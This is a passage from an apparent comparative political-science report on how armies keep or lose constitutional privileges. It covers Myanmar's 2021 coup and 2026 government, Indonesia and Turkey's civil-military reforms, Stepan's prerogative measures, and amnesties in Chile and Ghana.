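The weakness of this account is that a commander cannot carry out a coup alone. New Mandala's *Behind the coup* argues that the commander needed broad support among his subordinates, who had less to gain from his career. But some of them shared his problem, because senior officers retire young and had counted on second careers in government, and the USDP could not win elections. "There's no longer any place for these senior military people to go," the researcher Gerard McCarthy told the Los Angeles Times' *With a coup, Myanmar's military upended its comfortable status quo* (2021).

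Barany puts more weight on the election defeat. He thinks the generals had no idea in 2008 how much people detested them, and could accept one landslide against them but not two. But the 2020 result was only slightly worse for the army than the 2015 result, which the army had accepted, and did not change the army's legal position. Humiliation is a better explanation if the second defeat persuaded officers that the first had been no accident and that their party would never govern again.

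Others think the army feared a gradual loss of power. FIIA's *Myanmar's generals recoup* says that the NLD's attempts to rewrite the constitution probably deepened the army's distrust. New Mandala replies that those attempts were mostly symbolic, since the officers could always veto them, and that Suu Kyi had gone to great lengths to please the army. But the veto protected only the text of the constitution. The army's losses after 2015 came through ordinary laws, or because civilians declined to act. It could next have lost the choice of Min Aung Hlaing's successor, because the president decided when the security council met. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls the takeover a "political veto by coup", an apt phrase because the army had no lawful veto over who governed.

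This also resembles Fearon and Francois's warning that governments take back concessions gradually, and that an army may strike when it sees that democracy is about to become secure. But the evidence that the army was growing weaker is poor. Michaels reports that its arms imports from 2011 to 2020 were more than double those of the previous decade, and that it repelled every joint offensive by its main armed opponents. Officers had more reason to worry about their place in politics than about their military strength.

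Mistaken confidence on both sides contributed to the coup. Suu Kyi may have thought the threat of one was a bluff. The generals were largely right to expect that some smaller parties would work with them and that neighbouring governments would look away, but they misjudged the public. Mass protests and strikes grew into a civil war that had killed nearly 93,000 people and displaced more than 3.6 million by April 2026, according to *Myanmar coup leader Min Aung Hlaing elected president* (Connor, 2026). This mistake explains why the generals expected a coup to be easy, but not why they wanted one.

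New Mandala also takes seriously the possibility that the generals believed their claims of election fraud, which they repeated consistently for weeks. Election observers found no evidence of fraud. The army's first charge against Suu Kyi concerned unregistered walkie-talkies, which is odd if the generals thought she had stolen an election.

The retirement date best explains the coup's timing, and the USDP's collapse best explains why other officers went along. Reserved seats could not remove either danger, because they protected the army as an institution against changes in the law, while the officers who decided on the coup were worried about their own futures.

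The guarantees also restrained only the civilians. They gave the army nothing more to lose from a coup, and its control of both soldiers and police made one easier. Section 432 even bars legal action over "legitimate measures" taken under an emergency, so a takeover that passed for lawful gave the army a new immunity.

In 1990, when Myanmar's army had no reserved seats, the NLD won an election and the generals refused to hand over power. After the NLD won again in 2015, they let it govern for five years. The reserved seats may well have made that possible, though the army also wanted the investment and diplomatic recognition that came with an elected government.

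### The army's government of 2026

The junta's election commission dissolved the NLD in 2023. Voting took place in three rounds in December 2025 and January 2026, in 263 of the country's 330 townships. The USDP won 339 seats, which together with the officers' 166 makes 505 of 586, or about 86 percent, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The party got only about 44 percent of the vote, or some 5.8 million votes in a country of more than 50 million people (Dunant, 2026, *Myanmar's "election" reveals hairline cracks in military rule*).

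With their 505 seats, the army and its party can now pass any amendment in parliament, which takes 440 votes. Changing the entrenched clauses also takes a referendum in which more than 12 million people vote yes, about twice as many as voted for the USDP. That requirement protects the clauses only if officials count the votes honestly. In 2008 the junta held a referendum on the constitution, starting a week after a cyclone left about 140,000 people dead or missing, and announced that 92 percent of voters had approved it on a turnout of 98 percent.

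On 3 April parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes. The constitution bars a president from also serving as commander, so he gave up the post that had made him powerful to Ye Win Oo, a former intelligence chief and close ally. In February he had signed a law that lets the president create a Union Consultative Council of at least five members to advise and coordinate on security, foreign relations, peace talks and legislation. The Associated Press first read this as a way for him to keep influence without leading the government. By the time DVB's *Retired Myanmar general set for powerful role in new parliament, sources say* (2026) appeared, experts saw the council as a way for him to become president without loosening his hold on the army.

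Min Aung Hlaing's successor, Ye Win Oo, now commands the troops, so Min Aung Hlaing has to trust him to keep his word, much as a departing junta has to trust an elected government. Michaels notes that the previous rulers picked Min Aung Hlaing in 2011 partly because he seemed weak and easy to manage.

The USDP is a second worry for Min Aung Hlaing because its 339 seats give it a majority without the officers in reserved seats. Before the election, party leaders were telling intermediaries that they would keep him out of the presidency. He joined the party in September, but Khin Yi remained chairman, and a spokesman dismissed rumours of tension (DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026)). In October, Min Aung Hlaing appointed Yar Pyae as the new defence minister (DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister* (2026)).

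His position abroad has worsened. *ASEAN* (2026), a joint statement by the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar and a group of Southeast Asian parliamentarians, says that within one week the International Court of Justice implicated him in genocide and the region's leaders shut him out of their summit. The court rules on the responsibility of states and cannot imprison anyone, but such a finding gives him another reason to stay in office.

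### How Indonesia's officers left parliament

Indonesia's army gave up its reserved seats without a coup. Under President Suharto, a general who held power for three decades, officers had 100 of the 500 seats in the lower house. His government cut this to 75 for the 1997 election. Suharto fell in May 1998, amid an economic collapse and mass protests, and a 1999 law reduced the seats to 38. In 2002 the assembly that amends the constitution decided that voters would fill every seat from 2004, five years before the deadline it had earlier set for the officers to leave. The NLD's failed 2020 plan was similar but slower.

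The Indonesian seats were easier to remove. By 1999 they made up less than 8 percent of the house, far too few for a veto, and ordinary election law fixed their number. If the officers had wanted to keep them, they would have needed civilian allies.

They also had less to fear from elections, because no Indonesian party dominated as the NLD did. The largest party won 34 percent of the vote in 1999, and rival politicians courted the army's support. When President Abdurrahman Wahid tried to dissolve parliament in 2001 to save himself from removal, the army refused to help him, and he lost office. Retired generals could also win votes, which gave ambitious Indonesian officers a route to power that Min Aung Hlaing lacked. Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, one of the officers associated with reform, won the presidency in 2004, the year the reserved seats ended.

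The army kept other things that mattered to it, including a network of commands reaching down to the villages. Its officers also avoided punishment. A special court convicted six of the 18 people it tried over the 1999 violence in East Timor, but higher courts overturned all six convictions.

Comparing two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Myanmar was probably the harder case from the start, since the Stimson Center's *Transforming Civil-Military Relations* describes military control over its state, economy and society as exceptionally deep. Still, the contrast suggests that officers give up seats more readily when they expect to do well without them.

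Leaving parliament did not keep Indonesia's officers out of civilian government. Ye Myo Hein quotes two scholars who found that the armed forces' role in civilian affairs had grown under President Joko Widodo, who took office in 2014. In March 2025, under Prabowo Subianto, a former general, parliament raised the number of civilian institutions in which serving officers may hold posts from ten to fourteen. The additions include the attorney general's office and the disaster and counter-terrorism agencies. Students protested, while the government said that officers would have to leave the army before taking any other civilian job. As in Brazil, elected politicians widened the army's role. They did so by ordinary law, so a later majority could reverse the change the same way, whereas no elected majority in Myanmar could remove the officers' seats.

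## What happens when an elected government strips an army of its privileges?

Between 2001 and 2017, elected politicians in Turkey took away nearly every privilege that the army had written into the constitution. Turkey became more democratic for a few years, which is consistent with Valenzuela's argument that reserved domains obstruct democracy. It then became much less free than it had been when the reforms began.

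### What the junta kept when it left in 1983

On 12 September 1980, Kenan Evren, the chief of Turkey's general staff, and four other commanders dissolved parliament after fighting between left-wing and right-wing groups had killed several thousand people. They ruled for three years, closed every political party, detained about 650,000 people and had 50 hanged. In the English text on Refworld, the preamble to their new constitution describes the coup as a response to "a call from the Turkish Nation".

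*1982 Constitution* (1982), an English text of the provisional articles, contains the transitional rules. In a single referendum vote, officially 91 percent in favour, voters approved the constitution and made Evren president for seven years. Anyone who stayed away without a valid excuse lost the right to vote for five years. The other four commanders became a Presidential Council, which for six years examined new laws on subjects such as basic rights, secularism and martial law. During those years the president could send back any constitutional amendment, and parliament could override him only with the votes of three-quarters of its members, or 300 of the 400 deputies.

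All these powers expired in 1989, when parliament chose a civilian, Turgut Özal, to succeed Evren. The army's other protections had no end date. Provisional Article 15 barred constitutional challenges to the junta's laws and any criminal, financial or legal claim against the junta, its governments and the officials who carried out their decisions. E-International Relations' *Civil-Military Relations in Turkey* calls such clauses exit guarantees, and notes that the constitution written after the 1960 coup also protected the laws of its ruling military council.

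The constitution also kept a permanent National Security Council, whose English name is the same as the junta's. Five officers sat on it with the president, the prime minister and three ministers, and the government had to give priority to the council's decisions. The army's own promotions board decided officers' careers, and no court could review its decisions. A separate law gave the armed forces a duty to protect the republic, which officers read as permission to remove a government.

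In February 1997 the officers on the Council gave Necmettin Erbakan, the Islamist prime minister, a list of measures against religious activism. He resigned in June, and the Constitutional Court later closed his party. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, count this as the fourth successful military intervention since 1950, after those of 1960, 1971 and 1980.

### The reforms of 2001 to 2004

A coalition unconnected to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's present leader, made the first cuts to the army's privileges. The European Union had accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership in December 1999, on condition that it met democratic standards, including civilian control of the army. In October 2001 parliament gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council and made its decisions advisory. It also repealed the paragraph that shielded the junta's laws, but kept the junta's own immunity.

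The army distrusted Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP), which former members of Erbakan's movement had founded. The AKP won the November 2002 election with 34 percent of the vote but took 363 of 550 seats, nearly two-thirds, because of a rule the generals had introduced to keep small parties out of parliament. The rule required a party to win 10 percent of the national vote, and only two parties did.

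The AKP continued the reforms in 2003 and 2004. It took executive powers away from the Council's secretariat, allowed a civilian to head it and halved the number of regular Council meetings. It also removed the officers' seats on the bodies that supervise universities and broadcasting. The prospect of EU membership made these changes hard for the army to resist, since it had long presented itself as the guardian of Turkey's westernisation. General Hilmi Özkök, who led the armed forces from 2002 to 2006, largely accepted them. The AKP also had its own motive, because the EU's conditions gave it a respectable way to weaken the army, which had brought down Erbakan.

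### The online warning of 2007

In April 2007, when parliament still elected the president, the AKP nominated its foreign minister, Abdullah Gül, for the office. Late on 27 April the general staff posted a statement on its website that criticised Qur'an recitation competitions, among other things, as attacks on secularism, and said that the army took a side in the argument over secularism. The next day the government replied that the chief of the general staff answered to the prime minister. The Constitutional Court then stopped the presidential vote by requiring a quorum that the AKP could not reach alone.

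The AKP called an early election, raised its share of the vote to 47 percent and elected Gül president in August. It owed its victory over the army more to voters than to the earlier reforms. But those reforms had taken away the means the officers used against Erbakan, which may be why they posted their warning on a website instead.

The warning also helped bring about direct presidential elections. After the army and the judges tried to keep the AKP out of the presidency, the party proposed that the people elect the president, to prevent another blocked vote. In October 2007, 69 percent of voters agreed. Erdoğan won the first such election in 2014 and now rules as president.

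### Trials on forged evidence

The government then prosecuted officers for plotting. The Ergenekon case began after police found a cache of grenades in Istanbul in June 2007, and concerned an alleged secret network of officers, journalists and academics. The Sledgehammer case began in 2010, when a newspaper published what it said were army coup plans from 2003. By early 2012 prosecutors had pursued more than 300 officers, about sixty of them serving generals and admirals.

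Much of the evidence was false. Some of the Sledgehammer documents, supposedly from 2003, used a typeface that came with Microsoft Office 2007 and named organisations founded later. Courts nevertheless convicted more than 300 defendants in 2012. The following year another court gave İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the general staff, a life sentence in the Ergenekon case. Esen and Gumuscu (2016), in *Rising competitive authoritarianism in Turkey*, write that the AKP apparently used courts influenced by followers of the US-based cleric Fethullah Gülen to intimidate the armed forces.

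The cases collapsed after the government and Gülen's followers fell out. In December 2013 prosecutors began a corruption inquiry into people close to the government, and Erdoğan called the inquiry a Gülenist coup. A court acquitted 236 Sledgehammer defendants in March 2015. In July 2019 another court acquitted 235 Ergenekon defendants, finding no proof that the organisation had ever existed.

The trials still changed the army, because the acquittals came years after the officers had lost their posts. In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force, whose predecessors had removed governments, could only resign together in protest at the detentions. Erdoğan, then prime minister, replaced them within days.

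Provisional Article 15 did not protect the accused, because it covered only acts before parliament reconvened in 1983, when most of them were young officers. Their protection had come from the army's control over its officers' careers and its influence over the state. Officers in other countries could reasonably conclude that once an army loses its privileges, its officers may face false charges as well as true ones. In the inequality at the start of this report, P may therefore be very low even for an officer with a clean record.

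### The referendum of 2010 and the conviction of Evren

The AKP had enough votes in parliament to put constitutional amendments to a referendum, but not to pass them without one. It held the vote on 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after the coup, and 58 percent of voters approved a single package of more than twenty amendments. The package repealed Provisional Article 15, let dismissed officers appeal to the courts and restricted military trials of civilians. It also enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to seventeen, and the council that appoints and disciplines judges from seven members to twenty-two.

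The AKP had its own reasons to change the courts. In 2008 the Constitutional Court had come within one vote of closing the party. Defenders of the package could argue that a small circle of senior judges had been choosing one another, and the European Commission called the package a step in the right direction. But voters who wanted the generals put on trial had to accept the new courts as well, much as voters in 1982 could approve the constitution only by also making Evren president. Many liberals campaigned for the package under the slogan "not enough, but yes".

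The repeal allowed prosecutors to try the two surviving members of the junta, Evren and the former air force commander, Tahsin Şahinkaya. Their lawyers argued that the time limit for prosecution had passed and that the makers of a constitution could not stand trial under it. In June 2014 a court in Ankara convicted both men of overthrowing the constitutional order and sentenced them to life. Evren was 96 and had followed the trial from a military hospital. Both men died in 2015, before their appeals ended, so the convictions never became final.

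The guarantee worked almost perfectly for Evren, who was protected for nearly 28 years and never went to prison. The coup's victims got one verdict, which never became final and did not cover torture. Police have used force to break up vigils for them in recent years, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

### The coup attempt of July 2016

By 2016 Turkey's army had few legal privileges left. In 2013 parliament rewrote the law on protecting the republic to refer to threats from abroad. Gürsoy, a political scientist, writes that reform had brought the law on civil-military relations close to a democratic framework, and that officers' behaviour gave the impression that the army was out of politics.

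On the night of 15 July 2016 a group of officers seized bridges in Istanbul, took the chief of the general staff hostage and bombed parliament. Erdoğan urged his supporters into the streets in a video call shown on live television. Most commanders stayed loyal or passive, all the parties in parliament condemned the coup, and it failed by morning. About 250 people died resisting it. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement until his death in 2024.

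Caliskan (2017), in *Explaining the end of military tutelary regime and the July 15 coup*, argues that dismantling the army's political power contributed to both the coup attempt and its failure. The trials had removed many secular officers, and some of their posts went to men whom the government later identified as Gülenists. The same process had left the army divided and the public unwilling to accept military rule. Tank (2016) wrote a few weeks after the attempt that the military's political role had reached its lowest point, but that the institution was still being politicised.

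An army's legal position is not a reliable guide to its intentions. Myanmar's officers carried out a coup while they still had all their privileges, and Turkey's attempted one after losing almost all of theirs.

### Purges and a presidential system

The government suspended more than 2,700 judges the day after the coup attempt. It declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 and kept it until July 2018. Within two weeks it dismissed 149 generals and admirals, about two-fifths of the total. Over the next two years it dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, many of whom had no visible connection with the attempt.

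In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, 51 percent of voters approved a new constitutional system. It abolished the post of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers, govern partly by decree and choose four of the thirteen members of the council that controls judges' careers. The justice minister and his deputy, both presidential appointees, hold two more seats, and parliament elects the other seven. The amendments also abolished military courts, a reform that democrats in Chile and Brazil had sought for decades. Judged by the military's prerogatives alone, the amendments would count as progress.

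Erdoğan now commands the army far more directly than any civilian before him. After a graduation ceremony in August 2024, some new lieutenants drew their swords and chanted that they were soldiers of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. The defence ministry expelled five of them and three of their superiors the following January.

### Political freedom in 2025 and 2026

Freedom House gave Turkey 32 points out of 100 for 2025 and classed it as "Not Free". The score has fallen by 33 points since 2005, according to *Turkey earns worst due process score globally after sharp decline in freedoms* (2026) by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an organisation of Turkish exiles. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer lists Turkey among the countries becoming more autocratic, because it has become a stable autocracy.

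The pressure increased after the opposition Republican People's Party (CHP) beat the AKP in the 2024 municipal elections. Police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, in March 2025, days before the CHP formally chose him as its presidential candidate. The CHP said sixteen of its mayors were in jail by late October. In November, prosecutors charged İmamoğlu with 142 offences and sought up to 2,352 years in prison.

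In May 2026 an appeal court annulled the 2023 congress at which the CHP had elected Özgür Özel as leader, and reinstated his predecessor, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Özel and 90 other deputies left the CHP in July to found the New Party, which became the largest opposition group in parliament (ABC News' *Deposed Turkish opposition leader forms 'New Party' to challenge Erdogan* (2026)). The government says the courts act independently.

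The European Court of Human Rights (2026) disagreed in August, in the case of Osman Kavala, a businessman and human-rights defender whom Turkey has held since 2017. By fifteen votes to two, it ordered his release and treated his conviction as void. It described systemic prosecution of political opponents and structural weaknesses that make it easier for the executive to influence sensitive cases. On 3 November, Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026), a joint statement with two other legal groups, accused the authorities of using detention to keep opposition politicians out of elections.

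Two weeks later a court sentenced İmamoğlu to a further two years and one month in prison over the 2023 congress, and media reported a new ban from politics. He is already appealing against bans imposed in 2022 and 2025, and his corruption trial, with more than 400 defendants, continues (Al-Monitor's *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026)).

### Did the army restrain elected leaders?

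An elected leader who wants to stay in power indefinitely has to control the courts, the election authority, the broadcasters and the police. Before 2002, Turkish officers and judges who shared their outlook influenced several of these bodies, and a prime minister who went too far risked being forced from office, as Erbakan was. Once that risk had gone, only voters could remove Erdoğan, and he could use the same bodies to make this harder. This is the strongest argument that military tutelage can restrain elected autocrats. The Middle East Institute's *The New Civil Military Relations in Turkey* (2022) describes a similar sequence, in which the AKP gradually ended the army's control of politics and took control of the army itself, before the failed coup opened the way to a personalist regime.

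The army's tutelage also harmed elections less directly than Erdoğan's rule has. Officers did not stand for office, so after 1983 they had little reason to rig the count and instead limited what the winners could do. Governments regularly lost elections before 2002, but the AKP has held power since then, except for a few months in 2015 when it had no majority.

None of this means the army was defending democracy. It removed elected governments four times, and according to Al-Monitor (2017), Turkey spent a third of the republic's first 93 years under martial law. Courts that shared the army's view of the republic closed more than twenty parties, mostly Kurdish, Islamist or left-wing. The army acted against politicians it considered a danger to secularism or national unity, and it is hard to find a case where it acted against one for weakening the courts or the press. The junta also created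 many of the tools Erdoğan used, including central control of universities and an election threshold that turned a third of the vote into two-thirds of the seats.

Military threats also often failed to produce the intended result. The closure of Erbakan's party led its younger members to found a more successful one. The 2007 warning resulted in a landslide for the AKP and a directly elected president, and the 2016 coup attempt led to two years of emergency powers for Erdoğan.

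Critics of the army therefore blame captured courts and a weak opposition instead. Esen and Gumuscu say the judiciary's subordination began with the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer trials and the 2010 referendum. ABC News reported that many analysts called Kılıçdaroğlu's thirteen years as CHP leader ineffective. Secular politicians may also have made less effort to win over religious voters while they could expect generals and judges to stop the AKP.

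Weak opposition explains the years up to 2023 better than the years since. The CHP won in 2024 under Özel, and the government responded by jailing its mayors. A court then removed Özel. A strong opposition has not been enough where the government can rely on the courts.

The courts are the better explanation, but defenders of military tutelage can still reply that the AKP captured the courts in the name of ending tutelage. Prosecutors held the trials to expose coup plotters, and the government promoted the 2010 constitutional package as a reckoning with the 1980 coup. A government that still feared the army might not have been able to do either.

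### What the order of events can settle

Turkey shows that reducing military prerogatives does not always bring more democracy, but it does not show that removing them caused the decline. Esen and Gumuscu argue that by 2015 Turkey had become a case of *competitive authoritarianism*, in which elections are real but unfair. The definition they borrow from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way excludes any regime in which unelected guardians restrict elected officials. Turkey could not have met that definition while the army kept its veto, whatever Erdoğan did. It is therefore partly true by definition that military tutelage ended before competitive authoritarianism began.

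Turkey's parliaments passed the legal reforms of 2001 to 2004 to meet conditions set from outside, and these reforms did not bring one-man rule. By one widely used index, Turkey remained an electoral democracy until 2014, although its score had been slipping since about 2005. The sharper damage came later, after the trials, the remaking of the courts and the purges. This suggests that how a government removes an army's privileges matters at least as much as whether it does. Chile's reformers needed the votes of the right to remove the army's privileges in 2005, so they could not use the occasion to take over the courts, whereas the AKP needed only its own deputies and a majority in a referendum.

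But the prospect of EU membership weakened in the same years. The EU opened membership talks in October 2005 and froze part of them in 2006 over Cyprus, and leaders in France and Germany said they did not want Turkey as a member. Erdoğan thus lost his fear of the army and his main external reason for restraint at nearly the same time, and Turkey's history alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

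## How are military prerogatives measured, and how long do they last?

Brazil's army left office with few written privileges but kept a good deal of influence. Turkey's army had many written privileges and lost nearly all of them within sixteen years. The classic attempt to measure and compare the power of such armies is Stepan's *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), a study of Brazil and its southern neighbours.

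### Stepan's eleven prerogatives

Stepan graded each of his eleven prerogatives low, moderate or high. The table applies his list to Chile in March 1990, when the generals left office, and in 2020. The grades are a rough illustration, and another coder might change several of them.

| Prerogative | Chile, March 1990 | Chile, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Political role of its own in the constitution | High: guarantor of the institutional order | Low: role ended in 2005 |
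| Relationship to the president | High: he cannot dismiss a commander | Low: he can, by reasoned decree |
| Coordination of defence | Moderate: civilian minister, weak powers | Low: minister oversees a joint staff |
| Serving officers in the cabinet | Low: none | Low: none |
| Role of the legislature | High: guaranteed budget and copper money | Moderate: copper law repealed, scrutiny still thin |
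| Civilian officials in defence | High: very few | Moderate: more, alongside many officers |
| Intelligence | High: mostly in military hands | Moderate: civilian agency, but each service keeps its own branch |
| Police | High: under the defence ministry | Low: under the interior ministry |
| Promotions | High: commanders control them | Moderate: commanders propose, the president signs |
| State enterprises | Moderate: officers run arms and shipbuilding firms | Moderate: little change |
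| Courts | High: military courts try civilians | Low: no cases with civilian defendants or victims |

If each prerogative scores 0 for low, 1 for moderate and 2 for high, Chile's total falls from 18 out of 22 to 5. A stricter coder who left the legislature, the civilian officials and intelligence at high would get 8, which is still a large fall. A simple total is flawed, though, because it gives an admiral who runs a shipyard as much weight as a commander whom the president cannot dismiss.

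The list also omits amnesties, because it covers only the prerogatives that the armed forces hold as an institution. Chile would still have scored about 18 in 1999, when judges were already making its amnesty ineffective, because its major reforms of intelligence, the constitution, the police and the courts all came in 2004 or later. A high score therefore doesn't show that retired torturers are safe from prosecution.

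Stepan's second axis is *contestation*, meaning open conflict between the army and the government over trials for past crimes, the army's mission and organisation, or its budget. Chile was high on both axes in 1993, when the army put soldiers in combat gear around its headquarters. By 2020 it was low on both, which Stepan calls civilian control. He calls the combination of many prerogatives and little contestation "unequal civilian accommodation", and his main example was Brazil in the 1980s. Officers there ran the national intelligence agency and the service ministries. President Sarney's government did not challenge this, so the army had little reason to protest.

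### Later measures of civilian control

An army that gets what it wants has no need for a coup, so the absence of coups is weak evidence of civilian control. Kuehn (2016), in *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies*, therefore defines civilian control as the ability of civilians to settle any political question themselves, hand tasks to the military and take them back, and check how the military carries them out.

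Kuehn and Aurel Croissant went on to measure this in 66 democracies that emerged between 1974 and 2010. As Grewal (2024) explains in a review of their book, *Routes to Reform*, they studied each country in depth and judged who was in charge in five areas:

- recruitment to political office
- public policy outside defence and security
- internal security
- national defence
- the military's own organisation, including promotions and procurement

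New democracies did well in the first two areas but made slower progress or none in the other three, where outgoing armies usually ask for reserved domains.

Kuehn and Croissant tested eleven possible influences on civilian control, and only economic development and the strength of civil society were statistically significant. The army's control over the transition was not, which counts against the view that the terms of exit shape what follows. Grewal cautions that the data leave out democracies that lasted only a year or two, and that coups tend to come early, so the most powerful armies may have destroyed their democracies before these could be counted.

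Countries with more civilian control of the military had longer-lived democracies and better protection of civil and political rights. But where an elected leader dismantled democracy, armies that helped him tended to be under firmer civilian control than armies that stood by, perhaps because soldiers who obey civilians will also obey an order to close a parliament.

The Political Roles of the Military dataset covers dictatorships as well. Croissant, Eschenauer and Kamerling (2017) introduced it in *Militaries' roles in political regimes*, with 120 countries and 138 periods of unbroken rule by one regime between 1999 and 2012. A later version runs to 2016. Coders record six things as of 1 January each year: whether the regime began with a military takeover or a civil war, whether the leader is a current or former officer, whether the defence minister is a serving officer, whether the military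 can veto policy, whether the government uses the military against opponents at home, and whether soldiers go unpunished for crimes.

Most of the data come from Freedom House, the US State Department's human-rights reports and the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German foundation's expert assessment of developing and post-communist countries. The researchers combine them into one index for armies that rule and another for armies that support other rulers. They find that military governments and coups have become rarer, but armies remain powerful in many regimes and now exert influence through more discreet channels.

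The coding rules can produce odd results. In Croissant, Eschenauer and Kamerling's codebook, *Political Roles of the Military 2.0* (2018), a regime's military origin no longer counts after 25 years. Myanmar's generals seized power in September 1988, so on a literal reading their regime's military origin stops counting in January 2014, when a former general was governing under the generals' constitution. The codebook also gives a retired officer a score of 0.8 as head of the regime but 0 as minister of defence.

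Kenwick (2020), in *Self-Reinforcing Civilian Control*, uses a statistical model that covers all countries from 1945 to 2010. A *latent variable model* treats civilian control as something nobody can observe directly and estimates it from several imperfect signs, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to easy and hard questions. In a common form, the chance of seeing a given sign, such as a civilian defence minister, is

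P(sign) = F(a + bθ)

Here θ is the hidden level of control in that country and year, a reflects how common the sign is, b measures how closely the sign follows control, and F turns the result into a probability. In Kenwick's version, control can reinforce itself over time, so two countries with identical laws can get different estimates if one has had them for three years and the other for thirty.

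Kenwick finds strong evidence that civilian control strengthens itself, but only gradually, over several decades. He argues that soldiers come to accept civilian rule as a norm and senior officers learn that a challenge would probably fail. Turkey's attempted coup of 2016 came nineteen years after the army had last forced out a government, which suggests that two decades without an intervention may not make civilian control secure. But armies that do not want power also stay under civilian control the longest, so some of the apparent strengthening may only reflect which countries remain under it.

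### Problems that the measures share

Good laws do not guarantee civilian control of the military in practice. Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey (2019), in *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned*, compiled biographies of the civilian staff in the defence ministries of Israel, India, Taiwan, Spain and Poland. They had reason to expect strong civilian control in these countries but found weaknesses. Kuehn had named Spain and Poland among the new democracies with considerable civilian control.

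A quiet army is also hard to interpret. Grewal says the test is whether soldiers obey orders they would rather not obey, but an outsider seldom knows what they would rather do. They may agree with the order, or the government may have cleared it with them beforehand. Jaskoski (2012) adds a third dimension to privileges and protest, which is whether the army performs the missions it receives. Her main case is Peru since the 1990s. An army that neither protests nor performs its missions would look obedient on both of Stepan's axes.

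Finally, the measures depend on coders' judgement. To grade impunity, Croissant and colleagues must decide whether punishments are "highly disproportional" to the crimes. Their veto item reuses the judgements of Bertelsmann's experts, so datasets may agree only because they share a source.

### How long do inherited constitutions last?

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2018) track written guarantees. They find that 80 of 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006 (66 percent) took place under a constitution from the previous dictatorship.

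That share is higher than the 39 of 80 since 1945 that Fearon and Francois cite from the same two scholars. In an earlier article, *Dealing with Dictators* (2014), Albertus and Menaldo counted 54 of 113. Part of the gap comes from coding. The book counts Poland, Romania and Spain as inheriting a constitution, although they replaced their old ones within three years, and the article does not.

At least 56 of the 80 constitutions banned left-wing parties or let a court ban them, at least 42 protected property rights, and at least 38 prohibited retroactive punishment. Many ordinary democracies also protect property and forbid retroactive punishment, so not all of these provisions were special treatment for the old regime. More specific privileges are rarer in the data, which list a military veto in eleven cases and appointed senators in three, though some entries are incomplete.

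By 2006, democratic governments had changed 50 of the 80 constitutions, including 26 that they replaced or annulled. Eight democracies had collapsed before making any change, and 22 still had the original text.

Albertus and Menaldo then estimate how quickly constitutional change comes, allowing for the chance that a return to dictatorship comes first. The rate is about 2.6 times as high once the former dictator is dead, with a wide 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 5.4 times. The death of a caretaker who had held office for less than a year to organise elections made no detectable difference. They take this as a sign that the dictator matters because the old regime's supporters rally around him.

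The timing of change often depends on the economy. A slump after the dictator's death makes change more likely, but one during his lifetime has no detectable effect. The measure includes minor amendments, and the results are somewhat weaker for major ones alone.

The 2014 article examines whether such constitutions protect the dictator himself. Among the last rulers before each transition, five of the 54 who left an inherited constitution in force (about 9 percent) suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24 percent).

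However, a year is a short period for judging whether a dictator escaped punishment. Pinochet, Turkey's Evren and Uruguay's Álvarez all count as unpunished, although British police later arrested Pinochet and courts at home convicted Evren and Álvarez. The old objection that a strong regime can both impose a constitution and frighten prosecutors also applies. Albertus and Menaldo try to isolate the constitution's effect by using the strength of the state and the legislature before the transition. This works only if neither affected the dictator's fate in any other way, and a strong state could easily have protected him directly.

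### What ends a guarantee

Death and retirement reduce both the need for a guarantee and the number of people willing to defend it, though often too late for the victims, as in Brazil.

Military privileges can end when the old regime's allies split. Privileges that depend on votes last only while some party finds them useful, which is how Chile's appointed senators lost their seats. Albertus and Menaldo note that in a crisis a few survivors of the old regime may abandon their former partners in return for protection for themselves.

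Judges can undo an amnesty by reinterpreting it, as in Chile, without a majority in parliament. Generals who rely on an amnesty therefore have strong reason to care who appoints judges. Courts have much less power over budgets or reserved seats.

Foreign pressure seems to work best when someone in the country already wants the change, as with Pinochet's arrest in London and the EU's conditions for Turkey. The Inter-American Court's 2010 judgment has achieved much less in Brazil.

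A guarantee can also lose its value while the law stays the same, as Chile's minimum military budget did.

### Ordinary laws and entrenched clauses

A simple majority can usually repeal an ordinary law, but an amnesty often goes on protecting people after its repeal, as in Argentina in 1998. Guaranteed budgets and reserved seats end when the law that grants them ends, so constitutional entrenchment benefits the army as an institution more than the individual officer.

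Ghana also entrenched legal protection for individuals. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, seized power in 1979 and again in 1981, and governed through the Provisional National Defence Council until he became an elected president in January 1993. Section 34 of the transitional provisions in the 1992 constitution, which Peace FM Online quotes, frees the council's members, secretaries and other appointees from liability for "any act or omission" during its administration. It also forbids courts to hear such claims. Section 37 bars parliament from amending section 34 or section 37 itself.

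Judges still have to interpret a clause that legislators cannot change. In *Bilson v Attorney General*, Adade describes an August 1993 suit asking Ghana's Supreme Court to limit the indemnity to overthrowing governments, suspending constitutions and setting up military regimes. On that reading, a soldier would be safe from prosecution for the coup but not for killing a prisoner two years later. Chilean judges later got around their country's amnesty in a similar way.

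The indemnity has survived. A reconciliation commission heard victims in 2003 and 2004 but could not put anyone on trial. In 2012 the government accepted a constitutional review commission's advice to keep the clauses. Rawlings died in November 2020 without facing trial for the council's acts, after nearly 28 years of protection. Evren's immunity in Turkey lasted about as long, even though voters could repeal it by referendum and eventually did.

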